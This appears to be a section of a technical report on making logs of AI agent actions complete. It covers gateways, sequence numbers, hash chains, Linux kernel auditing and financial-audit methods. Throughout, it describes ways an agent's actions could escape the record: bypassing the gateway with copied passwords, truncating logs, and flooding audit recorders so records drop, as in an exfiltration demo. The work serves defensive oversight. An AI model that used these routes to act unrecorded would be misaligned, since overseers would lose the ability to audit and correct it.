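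### Complete for refunds but not for information

A covert channel can carry a card number, but it can't issue a refund on its own, because the payment company has to accept a request and change its ledger. A log can therefore be complete for refunds even if nobody can list all the information the agent sent out.

Information sent through a covert channel can influence which actions take place. In Gligor's example, a cheque-printing program contains hidden malicious code. An untrusted user sends the program instructions through a covert channel, and it prints cheques for questionable reasons. A record kept at the printer could contain every cheque and still not show where the instructions came from.

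The table of routes is also limited to those someone has thought of. Lampson says the same of his own examples and doubts that there is any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. On the network, the operator can block all connections except a short list of permitted ones, and then has to examine only that list. Comparing the gateway's log with the payment company's ledger also catches refunds made through routes that nobody thought to list.

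Suppose the refund agent's day of six actions was 3 March, no employee issued a refund that day, and the ledger and the gateway's log show the same three refunds. The strongest completeness claim the shop could defend for the gateway's log is then:

> The gateway's log has an entry for every refund that the agent obtained from the payment company on 3 March, by the payment company's clock, whatever route it used. This claim does not cover store credit, payments through other companies, information that left the shop, changes to the agent's machine, searches that the model provider ran, or the work of the courier's agent.

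If the network rules force all other traffic through the egress proxy, the shop can separately claim that the flow records list every outside address the agent's machine contacted through the proxy. The records would include the lookup site that the agent's script contacted, but not the customer's address that the script sent there. They also wouldn't show which other services a permitted site contacted, and the shop would need the name server's log to cover DNS lookups.

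The claim about refunds is harder to defend on a day when employees also issue them, because a script with a copied staff password could request a refund that the ledger lists under an employee's name. The shop would have to ask each employee to confirm the refunds under their name, and treat any that nobody recognises as possibly the agent's. It would also have to repeat the comparison every day, because a job that the agent left behind on 3 March could request a refund on 4 March.

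## Finding missing entries with sequence numbers, counts and heartbeats

The shop can check its refund log against the payment company's ledger, but many actions leave no ledger to compare with. For those, the log itself has to show that an entry is missing, which sequence numbers can do. If a gateway numbers the requests it receives and an auditor finds entry 6 followed by entry 8, the gateway probably received a request 7. Accountants check prenumbered documents for the same reason.

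The same-records lemma still applies when entries are numbered. If an action doesn't use up a number, the log is the same as if the action had never happened. Whether a gap reveals a missing action therefore depends on which component assigns the numbers, and when.

### Gaps, closing counts and heartbeats

Suppose the gateway numbers ten requests from 1 to 10 and sends an entry for each to a separate log store, but the store receives only entries 1 to 6 and entry 8. An auditor can discover that entry 7 is missing by sorting the entries and checking for gaps between consecutive numbers. Entries 9 and 10 are also missing, but this check can't detect their loss, because the store would look the same if the gateway had handled only eight requests.

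A closing count exposes entries missing from the end of the log. At the end of the day, the gateway reports that the last number it issued was 10. The store holds seven different entries, so three are missing, and the auditor can list them as 7, 9 and 10. Heartbeats do the same job during the day. They are short messages that give the highest number issued so far, and the gateway sends them at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened. If heartbeats arrive every minute, a loss at the end stays hidden for about a minute. If they stop, the auditor can't tell whether the gateway was idle, broken or cut off, and should treat everything after the last heartbeat as unknown. The gateway should sign the closing count and heartbeats or send them somewhere other than the log store. Otherwise, a person who deletes entries 9 and 10 can change the closing count to 8.

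A gap doesn't show what the missing entry contained or why it is missing. The entry may still be on its way, or a full queue may have dropped it, as can happen in an operating system's audit log. Someone may have deleted it, or the gateway may have assigned the number and crashed before writing the entry.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a service that can narrow down the cause of a gap. The service runs on a separate machine from the agent and records each decision about a tool call in a row with a sequence number and the fingerprint of the previous row. Its check reports gaps in the numbers separately from mismatched fingerprints. If row 8 holds the correct fingerprint of row 6, the service probably never wrote a row 7. If it holds a different fingerprint, row 7 probably existed and later disappeared. To keep routine deletion from creating gaps, the service erases the contents of old rows but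 keeps the rows themselves, and logs the erasure.

Gap detection is much older than AI agents. *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), the internet standards document RFC 5848, added signed blocks to syslog, a common protocol that computers use to send log messages to a collector. Each block contains the hashes of 1 to 99 messages, the number of the first message and a count of the messages. The collector looks for a message that matches each hash, and a hash with no match means a message is missing. If a copy turns up later, the collector can check it against the hash.

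A signed block can also work as a closing count. If messages 9 and 10 get lost but the block that covers them arrives, the collector can detect that both are missing. With one of the suggested settings, the signer sends a block within 30 seconds of the first message it covers and then resends it five times. But a block must cover at least one message, so a signer with no new messages sends no new blocks, and the collector can't distinguish it from one that has lost its connection. An operator could fix this by having the gateway log a routine message every minute.

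### Who assigns the number

If the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry, an action it doesn't record gets no number. In the hypothetical log that records three refunds and omits a fourth, the entries would still be numbered 1 to 3. A gap would appear only if an entry went missing after the harness wrote it.

A harness could instead number every tool call as soon as the model's reply arrives, which would help reveal accidental omissions. For example, when SWE-agent rejects a reply with three tool calls, those calls would use up three numbers and leave a gap in the saved file. Numbering wouldn't help against a harness that someone has altered to hide actions, because the altered harness could skip the numbering.

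A gateway can number each request before it checks, forwards or records it. Any failure between numbering and storage then leaves a gap in the sequence, so an auditor can check every day whether requests are being recorded, rather than only when engineers send trial requests. This check still assumes that the gateway numbers every request it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway in hardware that can prove which version of the software it is running. Outsiders could then confirm that it runs the published code, although a stolen key or a route that bypasses the hardware would remain a risk.

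A script that calls the tool server directly leaves no gap in the numbers assigned at the gateway. To catch such calls, the tool server has to require a number before it acts. The gateway would sign each number together with its request, and the tool server would refuse any request with an invalid signature or a number it had already accepted. A script that sent no number or made one up would fail the signature check, and one that copied an entire earlier request would be refused for reusing its number. If the tool server logs its refusals, each attempt leaves an entry there with no counterpart at the gateway.

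The tool server has to store the numbers it has accepted. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) tested a similar check on signed records of human decisions about halted agents. The test submitted one valid record 1,000 times. A verifier that checked only whether the record was recent accepted all 1,000 copies, while one that also kept track of identifiers accepted the first and rejected the other 999.

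This arrangement protects only the tool server that checks the numbers. If the script has the payment company's password, it can skip both the gateway and the tool server. The check is most useful at the component that produces the effect, which for refunds is the payment company. But that company would have to agree to verify the shop's numbers, and it has little more reason to do that than to issue the signed receipts Figuera proposes.

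### Restarts, parallel gateways and retries

A gateway that keeps its counter only in memory starts again at 1 after a restart, so the store may then hold two different entries numbered 3. Kelsey and colleagues solve this by adding a session number that must increase at every restart. An entry's full number might then be session 5, message 3. A signer that can't guarantee the increase must always use session 0. The session number may go up by one each time, or it may be the clock time in seconds. Counting by one makes it easier to find missing sessions, because a reader who sees sessions 4 and 6 knows there was a session 5 but can't tell from two clock times whether there was a session between them.

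Each restart also makes it possible to lose entries from the end of the previous session without leaving a gap in the numbers. If the gateway crashes in session 4 after issuing number 10, but the store has entries only up to 8, then 9 and 10 are missing. Session 5 restarts at 1, so the numbering looks complete. To expose the loss, the gateway can save its counter to disk before using each number and begin every session with an entry giving the previous session's last number. Kelsey and colleagues warn that frequent restarts can make it impossible to verify the order of messages.

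A busy organization might run several gateways in parallel. Giving each its own counter is usually simplest, because gateways that share one have to wait for each other. The auditor then needs a list of the gateways from a source other than the log, because if every entry from one gateway is missing, the other gateways' numbers still have no gap. Signed syslog has a related problem when different messages go to different collectors. If the signer numbers all messages in one series, a gap at one collector could mean either that a message was lost or that it went to another collector. Signed syslog therefore lets the signer number up to 192 groups of messages separately, so that each collector can receive a complete series.

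Simultaneous requests to one gateway can also cause errors, because two parts of the program may read the same counter value. Fernandez ran 16 threads that each submitted 50 records to a shared log, using a lock to make them take turns. All 800 records were in the log afterwards, with no duplicates. Because the number of submitted records was known in advance, this small test checked completeness as well as concurrency.

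When the harness retries a refund request, the gateway may log the same refund as entries 11 and 12. The sequence has no gap, but anyone who counts entries will count two refunds. The harness should give each refund an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the auditor can group the attempts.

The gateway may also resend a log entry because the store didn't confirm the first copy. The duplicate is harmless if the store discards it. If the store keeps both copies, nine distinct entries and one duplicate will match a closing count of ten and hide a missing entry, so the auditor has to count distinct sequence numbers rather than rows. Two entries in the same session with the same number but different content need an explanation, such as a faulty counter or a forged entry.

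### Why a shortened hash chain still verifies

A hash chain is valid if each entry stores the correct fingerprint of the entry before it. If all ten entries of a chain pass this check, the first eight also pass on their own, because they don't depend on entries 9 and 10. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), which describes a system for screening genome-editing plans produced by AI agents, states that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Deleting the last entries therefore leaves a file identical to a log that had ended earlier.

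Bindschaedler and colleagues measured this weakness by editing and deleting single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain hash chain exposed the change at nine of the positions and missed it at the final entry. The resulting 90 percent detection rate is weak evidence of how well the chain would work in practice, because someone hiding recent actions would target the end of the log and could remove many entries at once. Sealing the entries in batches of 100 raised detection to 100 percent, but the 10,000 entries filled every batch exactly, so the test had no unsealed entries at the end.

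An outside checkpoint can expose such a cut, and it should hold both the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. Suppose an auditor recorded both when the log had ten entries. If someone then cuts the log to eight, the count will not match, and if they add two invented entries to restore the count, the fingerprint will not match. The auditor still needs the old count when the log has grown to fifty entries, because it shows that the old fingerprint belongs to entry 10. Ali and colleagues' verifier accepts both values from outside, but their release does not include an outside party to hold them.

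*Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a design that makes a checkpoint in every round of the agent's loop, so an undetected cut can remove at most one round of entries.

Earlier researchers approached the problem in two ways. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect the entries that a machine wrote before an attacker took it over. A version of the paper from the previous year, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps:

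1. The machine and a trusted server share a secret key, A₀.
2. The machine uses key Aⱼ to authenticate entry j.
3. It then calculates the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.
4. When the log is finished, it writes a closing entry and erases the last key.

H works in only one direction, so an attacker who gains access after entry 10 finds A₁₁ but can't calculate A₉. The attacker can delete entries 9 and 10 but can't write valid replacements or a valid closing entry after entry 8. The trusted server, which can calculate every key, will find that the log has no valid closing entry. A crash can also cause this, so a missing closing entry is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove tampering.

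Schneier and Kelsey note that the server can detect deletions only if the machine eventually contacts it. They also note that a machine that always has a reliable connection can simply send each entry to the server as it writes it. A gateway inside a firm's own network will often have such a connection.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the log's operator is dishonest from the start. Whenever a client submits an event, the operator must return a signed commitment, a fingerprint of the whole log tied to a version number. The client immediately passes it to independent auditors. When the log reaches version 15, an auditor holding the commitment for version 10 can demand proof that the later log still contains the earlier events unchanged. An operator who had cut the log back to version 8 and added new events couldn't provide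 that proof.

The paper's contribution was to arrange the fingerprints in a tree so that checks need less data. To prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes of data, while the prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The scheme works only if auditors use the commitments, and it depends on clients to submit events correctly. If the client is a harness that never submits a refund, the commitments won't cover that refund.

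### What 500 successful tests covered

In another of his tests, Fernandez used a log in which each entry has an authentication code. The software calculates the code from a secret key, the entry's sequence number, its content and the previous code. The test made five kinds of change to logs of ten entries, with 100 trials of each:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
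- replacing a code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and updating the second entry to match

The verifier detected all 500. None of the trials removed the last entry, which the chain alone would not have revealed.

More importantly, in every trial the experimenter damaged a finished log. If the software never recorded an action, there is no entry to damage, and all the codes in the log would still be valid, as with the shop's unlogged refund. To test for unrecorded actions, the experimenter needs a count of actions from outside the log, as in the test with 800 records.

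Other recent tests have the same limit. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports 2,000 trials, divided equally between edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, in which the software detected every change. It presents this as a check that the software works, since detection follows from the design of the chain. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) includes shortened records, which Fernandez's test did not. It reports 8,400 audits of altered records, 2,016 of them with the end cut off, and the checker never wrongly reported SUPPORTED. The checker returns UNKNOWN if a chain is broken or evidence is missing, which is the right response to a damaged record. However, the shortened records also existed in full before the testers cut them.

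### Recording an action before it happens

A gateway that forwards a refund request and then writes the entry can crash between the two steps, leaving a refund without an entry. To avoid this, the gateway can first store an intent entry with the request and its number. After the store confirms that the entry is saved, the gateway forwards the request and then stores an outcome entry. Databases use a similar order, called write-ahead logging, to recover from crashes.

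| When the gateway crashes | Entries in the log | What happened to the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Before the store saves the intent entry | None | The gateway never requested it |
| After that, but before the gateway sends the request | Intent only | The gateway never requested it |
| After the gateway sends the request, but before the store saves the outcome | Intent only | The company may or may not have paid it |
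| After the store saves the outcome entry | Intent and outcome | The outcome entry gives the result |

The second and third cases leave identical logs, so the auditor has to mark the refund's outcome as unknown. A wrong guess could lead the shop to pay the customer twice or not at all. The shop can find out whether the refund went through by looking up its identifier in the payment company's ledger. The outcome of some actions, such as sending a message to a service that keeps no records, will stay unknown.

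With this order, every refund that goes through the gateway has at least an intent entry, but some intent entries correspond to no refund. This is usually preferable, because an auditor can investigate an unexplained entry but has nothing to investigate when there is no entry. The harness could write intent entries too, but then an altered harness could leave out both entries.

If the log store is unavailable, the gateway can't save the intent entry and has to either refuse the request or forward it unrecorded. Schneier and Kelsey faced a similar choice about what a machine may do while it waits for the trusted server's first reply. They suggest that a high-security system might wait, while other systems could carry on with some actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues let actions continue when the public blockchain is unavailable. Their recorder still writes its local log, but there is a longer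 period in which someone could alter entries undetected.

If the gateway refuses requests when it can't write to the log store, its log stays complete, but every fault in the store interrupts the service, and anyone who can overload the store can stop the agent. If the gateway forwards the requests anyway, the service keeps running, but an attacker can act without a record by disabling the store first.

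A gateway can avoid most of these stoppages by saving entries on its own disk and sending them to the store later, refusing requests only when the disk is full. It can also apply different rules to different actions. A customer can usually wait an hour for a refund, so the shop should refuse refunds it can't record. It could reasonably let the agent keep looking up delivery dates, and an agent that passes on emergency calls should probably keep working too. If the gateway forwards requests without recording them, it should still number them. Then if the last entry before the outage is number 41 and the first one after it is number 58, the auditor knows that 16 entries are missing, though not what was in them.

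## Operating-system audit from the Orange Book to kernel audit subsystems

The operating system's kernel is a better place than any gateway to record actions on a single machine. The kernel is the system's core program, and the processor stops ordinary programs from using the disk or the network directly. To open a file or send data, a program has to make a system call, which is a request for the kernel to do it. Engineers have kept records of these requests for decades.

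Of the four premises behind a complete gateway log, the hardest to establish was that every action passes through the gateway, because an agent may have other routes. Within one machine, the hardware nearly guarantees that actions pass through the kernel. Kernel logs have failed mainly at recording those actions, and recording is the premise that engineers can test most directly.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

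*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the theory behind this arrangement for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. It describes a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use a file or a device. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and small enough to verify.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave the name "complete mediation" to the rule that a system must check every access to every object. They also advised designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Unix systems ordinarily use such a scheme, checking permission when a program opens a file and relying on that check for later reads. A record made only at the check would show that a script opened a customer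 file, but not how much of it the script read.

Mediation also doesn't imply recording. A monitor can check every access correctly and keep no record of any of them.

### What the Orange Book required of audit

The Orange Book, first published in 1983 and adopted as a Defense Department standard in 1985, sorted computer systems into classes by how far users could trust them. Systems in class C2 and above had to be able to keep an audit trail. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987) sets out the audit requirements that each class added.

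| Class | Audit requirement added |
|---|---|
| C2 | The system can record logins, the opening and deletion of files, printed output, and the actions of operators and administrators. Each entry gives the time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. |
| B1 | It can also record changes to security labels, and entries give the security level of the file. |
| B2 | It can also record events that might use a covert storage channel. |
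| B3 | It alerts the administrator at once to signs of an imminent violation. If they continue, it ends them in the least disruptive way. |
| A1 | Nothing further. |

Only systems in class B3 or above had to meet the full requirements of a reference monitor. A C2 system could therefore have a good audit trail and still contain flaws that let a program bypass it.

These rules cover what a system can record, but the administrator chooses which events it logs. The guide permits logging none, though it doesn't recommend this. It warns that an event nobody selected may matter later, and that nobody could then determine how much harm the omission had done. If a system met class C2, its owner could have kept a thorough log, but an auditor still has to find out which events the administrator selected.

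### Why the recorder belongs in the trusted computing base

The guide puts the software that records events, and the switch that turns recording on or off, inside the trusted computing base. The base must also protect the audit trail from unauthorised access and changes. By definition, a trusted computing base includes every part of a system whose failure would break the security policy. The recorder is such a part wherever engineers put it, because a program that could alter or skip it could act without leaving an entry, which would break the policy that every user is accountable.

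Putting the recorder in the kernel is also practical, because the kernel already handles every request to check permission. The recorder can use the same point and log refused requests as well as successful ones. But each addition makes the trusted computing base larger and harder to verify. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far too many to satisfy Anderson's requirement of a small mechanism.

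Administrators are a separate risk, because one could stop the audit, corrupt some files and start it again. The National Computer Security Center therefore recommends that different people administer the system and audit it. It also suggests giving one person the ability to turn auditing off and only a different person the ability to turn it back on.

### When the audit store is full

A complete record needs somewhere to go, and storage runs out. The guide lists five possible responses:

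- tell the operator and stop the system until someone restarts it
- save the records temporarily somewhere else
- delay new actions or slow down current ones
- stop until someone makes more space
- stop auditing, if the security administrator has decided on this

A gateway faces the same choice between the first and last of these when its log store is unavailable. The guide requires the system to log whichever response it takes, except that responses built into the software may happen automatically and leave no entry.

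The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, offers a similar choice. Under version 3.1's "Prevention of audit data loss" requirement, a product's specification selects one of three responses to a full audit trail: ignore new events, overwrite the oldest records, or block the events themselves, except those caused by an authorised user with special rights. The first two lose records despite the requirement's name, so a buyer has to check the specification to learn whether a certified product keeps everything.

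### One Linux record on its way to the disk

Red Hat's *System Auditing* lists several of these certificates for Linux Audit, the standard audit system for Linux. Slack's *syscall auditing at scale* describes how code in the kernel watches system calls and a separate program, called a daemon, writes them to a log. These are the system's two main parts.

Suppose the refund agent's script opens a file of customer addresses. The kernel carries out the call, compares it with the administrator's audit rules and, if a rule matches, creates a record before it returns control to the script. The kernel then queues the record in its memory, and the daemon reads it and writes it to disk. The record can be lost at any of these steps.

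| Step | How the record can be lost | What reports the loss | What the administrator can set |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call hook | No rule covers the call | Nothing | The rules |
| System-call hook | The kernel runs out of memory or exceeds its rate limit | The kernel's `lost` counter | The rate limit and the failure mode |
| Kernel queue | The queue stays full for too long | The `lost` counter | The queue's length, the waiting time and the failure mode |
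| Daemon | The daemon crashes with records in memory | No kernel counter, because the record has already left the kernel | How often the daemon saves records to disk |
| Disk | The disk is full | A message from the daemon | Whether to stop logging or shut the machine down |

When the queue is full, the kernel makes the script wait, by default for up to 60 seconds, according to the manual text that Pazdziora (2019) quotes in a bug report. If the queue still has no room, the kernel drops the record, increases `lost` by one and acts according to its failure mode. ManKier's *audit_set_failure* documents three modes. In mode 0, the kernel continues without reporting the failure. In mode 1, the default, it reports the failure through the system log and continues. In mode 2, it halts the machine. The kernel also applies this setting when it can't pass records to the daemon, according to *What constitutes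 -f failure?* (Grubb, 2013). The daemon has separate settings for its own errors.

Waiting can slow the whole machine, and one developer complained that his computer sometimes froze when his program read audit records too slowly. Grubb (2015), in *Auditd framework slowdowns (sometimes freezes) the entire system*, replied that this was intentional, because "we cannot let even 1 event escape the audit trail". Few administrators seem to want a rule that strict, and the default settings let the machine continue after records are lost.

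Mode 2 does enforce Grubb's rule, but it can crash a machine during ordinary use. Red Hat's *System crashed with the message "Kernel panic"* documents a machine with a limit of 16,384 queued records. The queue reached 16,385 during an ordinary file search, and the kernel halted the machine with its `lost` counter at 1. Bosch (2018) had similar crashes on a server after he installed a package of recommended security settings, which selected mode 2 and a queue limit of 8,192 records. His later status report shows mode 0, a queue limit of 524,288 records and 52 lost records.

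Halting the machine can also destroy records, because the kernel halts without saving the latest logs to disk, according to SUSE's *Understanding Linux Audit*. Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit*, stopped two test programs at random moments under heavy load and counted the audit records still in memory. Linux Audit had about 79,000 waiting after one program and 88,000 after the other. A halt caused by one dropped record could therefore lose thousands more, although nothing can happen unrecorded on the machine afterwards.

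By default, Linux Audit stops logging when the disk is full. In a three-minute test that simulated a mail server, it produced 26 gigabytes of records. At that rate, it would fill a 500-gigabyte disk in about an hour, and the machine would then keep running without a log.

When Solaris, Oracle's Unix system, has no room for more audit records, it can suspend the process that caused the event instead of halting the machine. It does this if its `cnt` policy is off, and the process resumes once there is room. If the policy is on, the process continues, and Solaris drops the record and keeps a count of dropped records. By default, Linux makes the process wait for a limited time, then lets it continue without recording the event.

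### How much goes missing under load

Sekar and colleagues chose two simple programs whose system calls they could count in advance, so they knew how many records to expect. One was postmark, which simulates a mail server, and the other was a script that repeatedly starts a tiny program. They set each recorder to log system calls for files, network connections and processes, up to 80 kinds in all.

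Linux Audit captured everything only because it slowed the programs enough to keep up with them. The script took about 5 times as long as usual, and postmark about 8 times. Sysdig, a widely used open-source recorder, doesn't make programs wait and drops what it can't process. It captured everything only after the experimenters slowed the programs by a factor of about three.

The eAudit recorder does less work for each system call than Linux Audit. Its records average 17 bytes, against 850 for Linux Audit, and it passes them on in batches. It lost no records in seven workloads, including one that made about 17 million system calls a second, and the workloads took 18 percent longer on average. Batching leaves a few hundred records in memory at any time, and an attacker who takes over the machine could erase them.

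However, eAudit did lose records in a later test, when Mao, Ujcich and Ma ran it with different schedulers (*Rethinking Provenance Completeness with a Learning-Based Linux Scheduler*, 2025). A scheduler is the part of the operating system that decides which program runs next, and a recorder that doesn't get enough turns can't empty its queue. The table compares the results of Mao and colleagues with those of Sekar and colleagues.

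| Recorder | Workload | Records lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | Simulated mail server | None, but about 8 times slower | Sekar and colleagues |
| Sysdig | Simulated mail server | About 60% | Sekar and colleagues |
| Tetragon and Tracee | Simulated mail server | About 90% | Sekar and colleagues |
| Sysdig | Web server, default scheduler | 5.9% | Mao and colleagues |
| Sysdig | File search, default scheduler | 39.34% | Mao and colleagues |
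| Sysdig | File search, scheduler called LAVD | 98.53% | Mao and colleagues |
| eAudit | File search, default scheduler | None | Mao and colleagues |
| eAudit | File search, scheduler called LAVD | 15.11% | Mao and colleagues |

These workloads are extreme. The file search made about 1.1 million system calls a second, enough to fill a queue of 8,192 records in under a hundredth of a second if nothing emptied it. Tenable's *Ensure audit_backlog_limit is sufficient* recommends a queue of at least that length. A longer queue helps with short bursts, but any queue fills if records keep arriving faster than the recorder can process them.

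An attacker can create such a load on purpose. In a demonstration by Mao and colleagues, five threads scanned a large directory while the attacker compressed a secret folder, uploaded it and replaced a maintenance script with a malicious one. Sysdig lost nearly all records during this time, so the reconstructed history contained none of the attacker's steps. The scan needs no special privileges, so an agent that can run shell commands could create the same load, and might do so by accident while searching a disk for a file.

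Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, describe this as a choice between two kinds of attack: an attacker can hide if the recorder drops records under load, or slow down everyone else on the machine if the recorder takes whatever resources it needs to keep them all. In their tests, Sysdig dropped up to 90 percent of records, while recorders that avoid dropping slowed applications by up to 59.1 percent on average.

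Their alternative, NoDrop, gives each thread of a program its own buffer. When the buffer fills, the thread must use its own share of processor time to process the records before it can continue, so a program that floods the recorder mostly slows itself. NoDrop kept every record and slowed three popular applications by 4.0 percent on average during a flood. But it needs a specific Intel processor feature, and Mao and colleagues couldn't test it because it runs only on an old version of Linux. They also argue that its design can freeze or crash the kernel.

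Mao and colleagues instead built Aegis, a scheduler that learns to give the recorder enough turns on the processor. With Aegis, neither Sysdig nor eAudit lost a record in any of eight workloads. In the most demanding tests with Sysdig, the work took about 49 percent longer than under the default scheduler, partly because Sysdig was processing records it had previously dropped. The earlier result for eAudit is a reason for caution, because a recorder that loses nothing in one laboratory's tests may still lose records under untested conditions.

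### What a system call doesn't record

Even a complete record of system calls may not answer an auditor's question. Suppose the refund agent's harness asks the payment company for a refund of 40 dollars. In simplified form, the kernel might record this:

```
connect  socket 7, address 203.0.113.20, port 443   success
write    socket 7                                    612 bytes
read     socket 7                                    388 bytes
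```

The record contains no order number, amount or refund. A question about an order's status could produce the same three lines. The recorders that Sekar and colleagues compared log a call's arguments but not the data that a program reads or writes. Logging that data wouldn't help much here, because harnesses normally encrypt web requests before passing them to the kernel.

The record also doesn't show why the harness sent the request. The harness may have been acting on the model's output, acting on an employee's approval, or retrying an earlier request. The Orange Book called for entries that an auditor could trace to the person a process was acting for. But a harness that serves many customers usually runs under one account, so the kernel attributes all of its calls to that account.

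System calls are much more informative about actions on the machine itself. The kernel can record that the agent started a script, which files the script opened, and which address it contacted. A gateway records none of this, so some researchers have built kernel-level observers for agents.

### What carries over to a gateway

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the harness as the kernel, tools as system calls, and the gateway as the network interface. Hardware protects a kernel from the programs it serves, but in all four agents they tested, the harness code that controls access to files ran with the same privileges as the code that processes input. A log kept by the harness therefore lacks the protection that justified putting the recorder in the kernel.

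Putting the gateway on a separate machine restores the protection, but the hardware no longer guarantees that every action passes through the gateway. Network rules and secret passwords have to enforce that instead, and an administrator can set up either one incorrectly. Kernel auditing has a similar weakness, because a program with administrator rights can change the audit rules. Linux lets an administrator lock the rules until the next restart, which is stricter than most network configurations.

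The loss rates in the table aren't estimates for gateways. A thousand agents that each make one tool call a second produce 1,000 requests a second, about a thousandth of the load in the file search. At that rate, a gateway can usually save each entry before forwarding the request without too much delay, so it has to choose between speed and completeness less often than a kernel does. Gateways that write their logs in the background, as Sysdig does, could still lose entries in the same way if a burst of requests overflows their queues.

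Operators can borrow several practices from kernel audit. They can give each agent its own queue, so that a flood of requests from one agent delays only that agent's requests. They can have the gateway count the entries it drops and send the count somewhere the agent's team can't edit. They should also test the gateway's recording at the highest request rate they expect, because both Sysdig and eAudit kept complete records in lighter tests but lost entries in heavier ones.

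Comparing the two records can also reveal actions that one of them missed. A kernel record of a connection to the payment company at 13:20, with no gateway entry near that time, suggests that something bypassed the gateway. The records match only approximately, because a program can send many requests over one connection. A script that reused an open connection for an extra refund might add only a few more reads and writes to the kernel record.

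## How financial auditors test that nothing was left out

A company can make itself look healthier by leaving debts out of its accounts, so financial auditors have long needed ways to find missing entries. They look for a second record of the company's transactions, preferably one that an outsider keeps. They need this record because they usually arrive after the year has ended, and because a manager can sign a loan agreement anywhere, so there is no equivalent of a kernel that every transaction must pass through.

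Many countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). ISA 315 covers the risk of misstatement, ISA 500 covers evidence, and ISA 505 covers confirmation, which means asking outsiders what their own records contain. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets similar standards for audits of listed companies.

### Occurrence and completeness

Managers who publish accounts make claims about them, which auditors call assertions. The assertions listed in ISA 315 include occurrence (each recorded transaction happened and belongs to the company) and completeness (no transaction was left out); ACCA, a professional body for accountants, reproduces the list. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, lists the same two assertions.

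Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. To test occurrence in a lamp shop's sales ledger, an auditor picks entries and looks for the delivery note behind each one. An invented sale probably won't have a note. To test completeness, the auditor picks delivery notes and looks for each one in the ledger. A note with no matching entry suggests an unrecorded sale. An auditor who started from the ledger could check every entry and still miss that sale.

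The US standard on sampling, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, states that an auditor can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to draw the sample from a source that includes the omitted items.

Auditors checking a ledger for omissions can find it hard to get a source that doesn't have the same gap. If the warehouse sent out a lamp without a delivery note, the shipment may be missing from both the notes and the ledger. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to ensure that. For stock, auditors can check the goods themselves. Study notes by Masomo Msingi describe a stock count in which the auditor traces some items from the shelf to the records, to test completeness, and others from the records to the shelf, to test existence. For money, the final source is usually a bank.

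### Procedures for finding omissions

If the warehouse uses prenumbered delivery notes, the auditor can first look for gaps in the numbers to check that no notes are missing, then trace the notes into the ledger to check that it includes them all.

With **control totals**, the sender and receiver of a batch each add it up and compare the results. For the three refunds in the shop's log, of $40.00, $15.00 and $62.50, the shop calculates a count of 3 and a total of $117.50. It might also add up the order numbers to get 3,220, which is useful only as a check. If the payment company received two refunds totaling $55.00, with order numbers that add up to 2,119, the missing refund is for order 1101. Totals can agree by accident if two errors cancel out, and they cover only what the sender put in the batch.

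Control totals are a kind of information processing control, a term defined in *Proposed ISA 315 (Revised), Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (Bahlmann and Minnaar, 2019). The draft uses "integrity of information" to mean completeness, accuracy and validity together, so an accountant who hears that a log has integrity may assume it is also complete.

In a **bank reconciliation**, the auditor compares the company's record of its cash with the bank's statement and explains any difference. For example, the shop starts the day with $1,000.00. Its books list the same three refunds, which leaves $882.50, but the bank statement shows $920.00.

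| | Dollars |
|---|---|
| Balance on the bank statement | 920.00 |
| Refund for order 1101, which the bank has not yet paid out | −62.50 |
| Balance the books should show | 857.50 |
| Balance the books do show | 882.50 |
| Unexplained difference | 25.00 |

The bank paid out a refund of 25.00 that isn't in the books. Someone could hide this by listing an invented deposit of 25.00 as still on its way to the bank, which would make the figures agree. The auditor therefore checks that every item listed as in transit reaches the bank within a few days.

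In a **confirmation**, the auditor writes to a bank or supplier and asks what the company owes it. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, lists the completeness of debts and unpaid bills among the things a confirmation can help test. A blank form, which asks the other party to fill in the amount, may give more reliable evidence than one that states the amount and asks for agreement, although fewer people may reply. A request that needs an answer only if the recipient disagrees gives much weaker evidence and, under the standard, isn't sufficient on its own.

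The auditor also has to send the request directly to the other party and receive the reply directly. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor must ask the other party to resend it to the auditor. For cash, the auditor can check the bank's own records instead of sending a request, and should consider asking the bank about other debts and guarantees. These steps don't help the auditor find debts owed to a lender the auditor doesn't know about.

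To search for unrecorded liabilities, auditors check payments made after the year ended. If a shop paid a supplier in January for lamps that arrived in December, it owed the money on 31 December, and its accounts for that date should include the debt. The PCAOB suggests sampling these later payments. The method works because suppliers want to be paid, but it misses debts that are still unpaid when the audit finishes.

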